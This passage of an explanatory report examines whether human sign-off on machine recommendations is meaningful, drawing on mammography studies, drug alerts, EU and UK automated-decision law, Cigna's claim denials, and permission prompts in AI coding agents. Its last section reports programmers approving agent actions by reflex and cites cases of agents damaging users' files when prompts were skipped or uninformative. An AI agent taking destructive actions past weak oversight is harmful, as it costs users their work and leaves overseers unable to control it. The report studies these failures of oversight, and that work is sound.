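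| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are very large, but the experiment had no unaided reading for comparison, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. The first ten suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

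Experience helped in the Pesapane experiment too. When the AI's rating came first, it misled the least experienced radiologists in 41.7% of altered cases and the most experienced in 30%. Each of these groups had only two radiologists.

Good readers also have more correct answers that a machine's advice could change to wrong ones. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues that Roy, Rashid and Mia cite, an earlier kind of cancer-detection software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. An average over all readers could hide this difference between the two groups.

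The problem may not be specific to machines. Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received the same advice labeled as either an AI's or a human expert's. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy under either label. This makes the medical results somewhat more relevant to proxy voting, where analysts and written policies produce most of the advice.

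### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

A doctor who must write down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer has to form some opinion of the case. This takes longer, because the doctor can no longer leave the first look to the machine.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much this helps. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. People, even physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

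In the Pesapane experiment, the order made almost no difference. The altered ratings misled radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when the AI came first and 61 of 180 when they had already read the mammogram themselves. The two counts aren't quite equivalent, because the 61 are cases where a radiologist dropped a correct first answer, while the 65 may include some where the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong rating without the AI.

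In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had all 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology, answer before seeing the AI's advice. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw it. The AI's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. In 48 decisions the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and the physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of them, or 35%. Recording a judgment first therefore far from guarantees that physicians will keep a correct answer. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first made physicians less likely to follow wrong advice.

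Clinicians still seem to benefit from AI when they are asked for their own judgment first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI as a first or second opinion. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

Recording a doctor's judgment before showing the machine's advice is useful even if it doesn't prevent errors. It lets researchers distinguish a doctor who already agreed with the advice from one who changed an answer because of it, which they can't do with a voting record. But a hurried reviewer who knows the machine's answer is coming could enter any plausible first answer and then switch. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether first answers get worse over time.

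### Explanations and displayed confidence

Heatmaps produced the most encouraging result. In the Pesapane experiment, they cut the rate at which altered ratings misled radiologists from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of their three rounds. They may have become better at the task or more suspicious of the AI by then, so the heatmaps may not explain the whole drop.

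However, *AI Consilium* reports that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

With written explanations, laypeople's accuracy in Xu's study rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but they deferred to the AI especially strongly when they saw the explanation before forming their own judgment.

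Citations can mislead specialists as well. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources that the AI cited supported its answer. These were the results in cases where the physician and the AI started out on opposite sides of the truth:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
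| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers whose citations they found unconvincing, so they weren't deferring blindly. But they gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more favorably.

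An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. A heatmap centered on healthy tissue might reveal a mistake, but a fluent paragraph can sound equally good whether the advice is right or wrong, and checking a citation properly may take longer than making the diagnosis.

There is less evidence on displaying a machine's uncertainty. The tool in the British eye-tracking study showed a suspicion score with each prompt. On one normal mammogram, it marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the tool. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. The researchers didn't test the tool with the scores hidden, and a low score on a real cancer could be just as reassuring.

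A machine can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper that Roy and colleagues cite. Withholding advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a disease. A designer would therefore have to decide whether fewer errors overall justify more missed diagnoses.

### Training, delays and required reasons

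The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not fully protect doctors from planted errors. It may have reduced their effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still scarce.

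People catch many more errors when finding errors is the whole task. Gertz and colleagues planted common mistakes, such as confusing left and right, in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones caught 80%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

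Those errors are probably easier to spot than a slightly wrong cancer rating, and a doctor checking a note knows what the patient said. According to the review, though, omissions may be particularly hard to notice. Checking also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which would add up to more than two hours a day for someone with thirty patients.

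None of these experiments tested a forced delay before approval. A ten-second wait on each of 1,000 recommendations would take almost three hours, and a reviewer could easily spend that time looking at another screen. A delay might help someone who clicks too fast out of habit, but it gives no new information to someone who has decided not to check.

Giving a required reason can also become a habit. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of a Saudi hospital's warnings about drugs that may be dangerous together. Physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%).

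These reasons may well have been honest, but a physician can select them without doing either. They would be better evidence of scrutiny if someone later checked whether the monitoring took place. Alanazi and colleagues didn't compare physicians who had to give a reason with physicians who didn't, so the study can't show whether the requirement changed any decisions.

### Drug warnings ranked by severity

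When clinicians respond automatically to a machine's drug warnings, they usually dismiss them. Some hospitals therefore rank warnings so that the dangerous ones stand out. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction service in 2004. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the hospital that didn't.

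Ranking probably helped, but the comparison covers only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. An acceptance rate of exactly 100% is also suspicious, because we would see the same figure if the software refused to process the order. Clinicians would then have complied without necessarily paying more attention.

A severity label alone isn't enough to make prescribers follow a warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings that a large teaching hospital had classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of the warnings, and many others were false alarms because the software didn't account for details of the patient's condition.

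Most of those overrides were probably reasonable. Pharmacists who reviewed them recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one warning in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who dismissed every warning unread would usually have been right. The best remedy may be to send fewer and better warnings, which also applies to the alerts that voting platforms send to investors.

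### When only 2% of recommendations are wrong

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 machine recommendations, 2% of them wrong, and catches 30% of the errors without overriding any correct recommendations. The reviewer catches 6 of the 20 errors, which lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.4%. The reviewer still agrees with the machine 99.4% of the time, enough to count as a robo-voter under the 99% cutoff.

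Proxy voting gives the reviewer little practice at catching errors. In the mammography experiments, about three in ten suggestions were wrong, so a reader met an error every few minutes. The proxy voting reviewer meets an error once in every 50 recommendations and notices one once in every 167 recommendations.

Feedback is also misleading. The reviewer knows about the 6 errors they caught but usually not about the 14 they missed, so they might conclude that the machine is wrong 0.6% of the time instead of 2%. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more, and then somebody has to trace it back to the reading. Every correct recommendation the reviewer checks gives them another reason to think checking is a waste of time.

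A reviewer catches fewer errors per hour as the machine improves. At three minutes per recommendation, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours, or about 8 hours for each error caught. If the error rate falls to 0.2% and the catch rate stays at 30%, each caught error takes about 83 hours. The catch rate might fall too. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cases of a disease as it becomes rarer. The same may be true of errors in a machine's advice, although looking for a tumor isn't quite the same as doubting a recommendation.

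One trial had nearly the same error rate as this example, but its results were more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had pathologists diagnose lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, the researchers found that a pathologist had lost accuracy by adopting the AI's mistake.

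That is 10% of the AI's errors, well below the rate of about a third in the Pesapane experiment. But pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 90%. In some of those cases they may have made the same mistake without AI, so following its advice would not have lowered their accuracy.

Planted test cases could provide the missing practice and feedback. A hospital could add 20 wrong recommendations to the 1,000 and tell the reviewer the right answer after each one. The reviewer would meet twice as many errors and learn of every planted error they missed. This would add 2% to the reviewer's work. The system would have to correct each planted error before it could affect a patient's treatment.

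Twenty planted cases are too few to measure well how often a reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. If the true rate is 30%, chance could easily produce a result anywhere from 10% to 50%. With 100 planted cases, the range narrows to about 21% to 39%, but the workload grows by 10%. The cases must also resemble the machine's real mistakes, or the reviewer will learn to recognize the tests.

None of these trials tested whether such feedback keeps reviewers alert. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes the closest example, a British study whose 22 readers prepared by working through 100 mammogram cases that showed the AI's decision alongside the truth. This seems a sensible way to learn where an AI goes wrong, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

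### Short experiments and routine work

The planted-error experiments may exaggerate how often doctors follow wrong advice in practice. Doctors may put less effort into a written case than into a real patient in their care. Researchers also choose plausible errors, while some real errors are absurd. But the experiments could also understate the problem, because participants know they are being studied and may become suspicious of an AI that is wrong 30% of the time.

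In routine screening, radiologists have sometimes trusted AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Stockholm hospital study that used AI as an independent third reader for 54,991 women. Radiologists called women back for more tests 4.6% of the time when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group. Multiplying the figures gives about 10 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags and 5 per 1,000 flags by a single radiologist, so radiologists more often dismissed the flags that were more likely to indicate cancer.

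*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) also found low use of machine advice. In the study, 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. This is evidence against the idea that busy professionals accept whatever a machine produces, though it doesn't show that they would catch a mistake in a draft they did use. As with the drug warnings, ignoring a draft may have been less work than reading it.

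AI can improve care overall despite automation bias, because good advice can help more patients than bad advice harms, even if doctors often fail to catch the bad advice. In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of 105,915 women, the group screened with AI had 16% fewer invasive cancers diagnosed between screenings than the group whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI (described in Hall (2026), *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

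Short trials are a particularly weak guide to how reviewers change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior under repeated exposure. They split the total effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

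total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when somebody first gets assistance. The habituation effect is the difference in outcomes between having had assistance all along and getting it for the first time now. As an invented example, if assistance at first raises doctors' accuracy by 8 points but a year of use makes them careless and lowers it by 5, the total effect after a year is a 3-point gain, while a one-day trial would show an 8-point gain. Habituation could also be positive, if doctors gradually learn when to distrust the machine.

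Wang and Baiocchi define a separate "skilling effect" as the effect on a doctor of using the machine for a period and then losing access to it, compared with never having had it. This matters for human review because a doctor whose skills have faded has less to check the machine against. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

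To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning doctors to have assistance throughout, to never have it, or to start or stop using it at different times. Planting a few errors each month would show whether the doctors became less likely to catch them as they got used to the machine.

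## Credit refusals and insurance denials signed off by people

In voting and medicine, mostly researchers ask whether a person really reviewed a machine's recommendation, but in European credit decisions the answer can determine whether a refusal was legal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". A lender can try to avoid this restriction by having an employee make the final decision, so regulators have had to say when an employee's approval counts.

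### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. It calculates them by comparing a person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

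OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. The CJEU answered in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

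The CJEU concluded that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that a score only prepares the lender's decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. As for the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

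The court also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of their score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. This also limits human review. A loan officer with full authority to ignore a low score can compare it with the applicant's payslips, but can't check whether SCHUFA gave an old debt too much weight.

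Under this ruling, Article 22 still covers the score when a loan officer signs the decision, if officers nearly always refuse people with low scores. The CJEU in effect treated a high rate of agreement as evidence of influence, which can mislead here as it can in voting. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores and refuses 970. If 950 of those 970 also earned too little to repay the loan, the bank would probably have refused them without any score, so the score probably changed the outcome for only about 20 people. The CJEU did not examine this possibility. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the result depends on a factual finding the CJEU took from the Wiesbaden court.

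### What the court left open

The judgment gives no figure for "draws strongly". It presumably covers a lender that refuses 97% of low scorers, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 70%, or one that combines the score with twenty other facts in its own model.

The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was illegal. German law might authorize the scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted this because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that provision was valid and whether the scoring met the GDPR's other requirements.

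The court also did not explain what a loan officer would have to do for a review to count, since it was ruling on the score and not on the bank's procedures. Its reasoning could apply well beyond credit, though. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

In a later ruling in February 2025, the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court and can't simply refuse to answer.

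### When a review counts

The EU's main guidance on human review is still a document that its national data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. It requires human involvement to be meaningful. According to Rijo, Article 22 therefore still applies if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces.

Regulators enforce the article. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* described a penalty for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case doesn't show how much human review would have been enough.

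The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gave more specific guidance in 2019, writing that reviewers need the authority to override an AI system and confidence that nobody will penalize them for using it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO also wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might count as solely automated. This seems a sensible use of agreement rates, because a high rate prompts a closer look but doesn't by itself settle whether the review was genuine.

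The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have discretion to change the decision. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The review must take place before the decision affects anyone. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's data doesn't count as review.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. This is much stricter than the SEC's guidance to fund managers, which suggests checking a sample of votes. Under the draft, the company should also record how the reviewer was involved.

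In an ICO example of meaningful human involvement, an automated clock flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Human involvement is not meaningful in another example, where a bank's system sets credit limits on its own and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it.

The criteria include neither a minimum time per decision nor a target for how often reviewers should overrule the system. Either would be easy to check, but also easy to meet without reviewing anything. Without them, companies have to judge for themselves what is enough, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising from November 13, still listed the regulator's final guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

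### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* wrote the regulators' test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. But the act also relaxed the rules on such decisions. Since February 5, 2026, companies have been able to automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although the change isn't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

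The safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it and letting them ask for human intervention, a review after the decision that could change the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this from human involvement, which comes before the decision and can keep it from being solely automated.

A British lender whose staff sign refusals without reading them can therefore call the process automated and offer these safeguards. In the EU, admitting that the process is automated could make the refusals illegal if none of the exceptions applied. British companies therefore have less reason to keep staff signing refusals they haven't read, much as fund managers have less reason to approve ballots they haven't read if they are allowed not to vote.

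Nominal signatures can take less staff time than reviewing refusals on request. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year. Signing each refusal after two seconds would take less than six hours in total. If the lender instead admitted that the refusals were automated, and 5% of those refused asked for a 20-minute review, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Those 500 reviews would probably correct more mistakes than the 10,000 signatures. The other 9,500 applicants would get no review, including any who had good grounds to complain but didn't know it.

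### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

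At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Credit assessment has no such rule, so one loan officer can sign off on a system's recommendation alone.

Awareness is a modest goal that a developer could arguably meet with a paragraph in the manual. Even after a 20-hour course on evaluating AI output, doctors in Pakistan did worse when given flawed AI advice. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the duty of awareness because it falls mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A developer can't do much about a bank that gives its loan officers 300 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also see problems in enforcing the duty. An inspector can check whether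 a warning appears on the screen, but not whether anybody has it in mind.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for credit assessment and other listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for these uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. National Law Review confirms that the earlier date covers credit assessment. The commission's consolidated text, which marks amendments, shows none in Article 14 itself.

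Some systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer. If a private lender is already using a high-risk system when the rules start to apply, the rules will cover that system only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The same regulation also relaxed a general staff training duty, so companies must now support their employees' AI literacy rather than ensure it.

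### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

A US dispute over health insurance offers much more direct evidence of how long reviewers spent. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy doesn't cover the procedure for that diagnosis, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor, who can sign the denial.

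In March 2023 ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit" and that denying 50 claims took ten seconds, according to Becker's in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna called the resulting lawsuit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. It gave a fuller defense in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed that May. Cigna wrote that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not support the patients' claims anyway, but it gave no figure of its own. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the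 diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed. Cigna also said that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims and that its doctors reverse denials on appeal when patients supply the missing evidence.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A doctor could glance at two codes without opening the patient's file, and the dispute is partly over whether that is enough. When the policy is clear and the codes are right, the file may add nothing. But if a clinic entered an imprecise diagnosis code, the file might show that the patient needed the test, which a doctor who looked only at the codes would miss.

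Cigna could also argue that its experts did the real review when they wrote the coverage policy, much as a fund does when it writes a custom voting policy. The ICO's draft would give that argument some support, because under the draft, automatically applying a simple rule isn't a separate decision. The ICO's example is a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. This exception seems a poor fit for decisions about medical necessity, which depend on the patient's condition.

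The patients rely on Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and on a California law that they say requires licensed physicians, not computers, to judge medical necessity. Neither is a general ban like Article 22. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves. Cigna had argued that the patients couldn't point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Drozd allowed the claims for breach of duty and unfair competition to continue. He also accepted that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

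When the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on August 24, 2026, two patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the patients ask by October 29 to represent a wider class, and that written arguments on that request run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case under way in Connecticut shares witnesses and evidence with this one. More than three years after the report, the California court still hasn't decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

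The patients have to find their evidence in those 2.1 million pages. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, so a regulator can start by asking the company for its records.

### Evidence that a signature was nominal

A court or regulator could look at how long reviewers took, how often they overruled the system, or what powers they had. In an invented example, a lender's system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and four employees with identical powers each review the whole list.

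| What the employee does | Average time per file | Refusals overruled | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything at once | Under 1 second | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 100 unusual files for ten minutes each and signs the rest after one second | 61 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| Reads every file for five minutes | 5 minutes | 16 | 16 |
| Leaves every file open for five minutes unread, then approves 20 applicants at random | 5 minutes | 20 | 0.4 on average |

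The employee who approves applicants at random has the best record on paper, because they overrule the most refusals and spend as much time on each file as the employee who reads carefully. A lender that set its staff a minimum time per file and a quota for overruling refusals would encourage this behavior.

Very short times are still the best of these three kinds of evidence that nobody read a file. At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, a doctor can read five words in 1.2 seconds. But 1.2 seconds is an average, and the individual times may vary widely. If a doctor denied 990 claims in 0.2 seconds each and spent 100 seconds on each of ten others, the average would also be about 1.2 seconds. The individual times would show whether Cigna's doctors stopped to look at any claims. Long times are much weaker evidence of scrutiny, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something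 else.

A low rate of overruling is ambiguous, like a fund's agreement with its advisor, because the system may simply be right. A company can also inflate the rate without assigning a quota, by setting the system to recommend refusal for some applicants it intends to accept and letting staff "overrule" those recommendations. Reviewers' reasons for overruling the system help show whether they examined the case. An officer who writes that the system counted the same debt twice has probably read the file. A reason such as "customer appears reliable" is weaker evidence because it could be written on any application.

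If a reviewer can't change the outcome, their approval is nominal however carefully they read. Having the formal power to change it is weaker evidence of real review, because a company can easily write that authority into a job description. Cigna said its doctors were free to disagree with a proposed denial, but we can't tell from that whether they ever did. It would be more useful to know what happened to employees who often used their authority, such as whether they missed their productivity targets or got worse appraisals.

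Appeals provide some evidence about the errors that reviewers missed. If a different doctor reverses many denials using only what was already in the file, the original review was probably poor. A reversal based on new evidence is a much weaker sign of a poor review. People who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, so a high reversal rate may exaggerate the problem. There may also be few appeals only because patients gave up.

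A regulator could avoid this bias by having independent doctors examine a random sample of all claims the system had marked for denial, whether or not anyone appealed. The sample would have to include claims that the insurer's doctors had refused to deny, because otherwise the regulator could estimate how many mistakes the doctors missed but not how many they caught.

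## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon, while a loan officer signs off once per applicant. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Before an action that could do damage, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt with the proposed command or file change. The programmer allows or refuses it, and the agent continues.

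When the AI company Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Programmers can also approve a whole class of actions in advance by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt or by writing an allow rule in the settings. An allow rule resembles a fund's custom voting policy, because the programmer decides once and the software applies the decision to later cases.

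### Ten prompts for one small repair

Suppose an online shop shows delivery dates a day early, and a programmer asks the agent to fix it. The agent reads the relevant files, edits three of them, installs a time zone package and runs the project's tests three times along the way. It then deletes a temporary folder, saves the new version and uploads it to the team's shared copy.

| Action | Prompts without allow rules | Prompts with rules allowing tests and edits |
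|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 0 | 0 |
| Running the tests three times | 3 | 0 |
| Editing three files | 3 | 0 |
| Installing a package | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting a temporary folder | 1 | 1 |
| Saving and uploading the new version | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

Ten such repairs a day would produce 100 prompts without the rules and 40 with them.

Reading each prompt doesn't always help, because the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds the program. The prompt looks the same in two projects, but the command deletes only temporary files in one and the source code and its whole history in the other, because a file in each project determines what the "clean" step deletes.

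*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

### How often programmers approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither article describes the sample or the period behind its figure, so the rise may not be meaningful. But users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting.

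Many users had also stopped seeing some of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow rule for commands. About 62% had at some point turned off prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how approval habits change with experience, using all interactive sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn here runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops with a question or is interrupted by the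 user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because a programmer who has turned off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step. Not all interruptions catch a mistake, either. Anthropic's model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

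*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from outside Anthropic, found a similar rate of interruption, at 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns. Users pushed back far more often after a turn had ended, correcting the agent after about 46% of their prompts. Programmers therefore seem to do much of their checking on results, which is sensible for code that can be rewritten but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

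### Why 97% approval doesn't prove that nobody looked

Anthropic suggests that such a high approval rate means many users are approving by reflex. They may be, but the rate alone is poor evidence of it, just as a fund's high rate of agreement with its proxy advisor is poor evidence that it votes automatically. If dangerous commands are rare, a user could refuse every one of them and still have a high approval rate. Most refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. For example, the programmer may prefer another package.

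The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan contains many choices that reasonable people disagree about, so users would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. Approving an unread edit can also be reasonable if the programmer can restore any file in seconds.

Programmers' own accounts are better evidence that some approval is nominal. Those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions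 without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The respondents were volunteers, and they decided for themselves what "carefully" meant.

### Whether people notice a dangerous command

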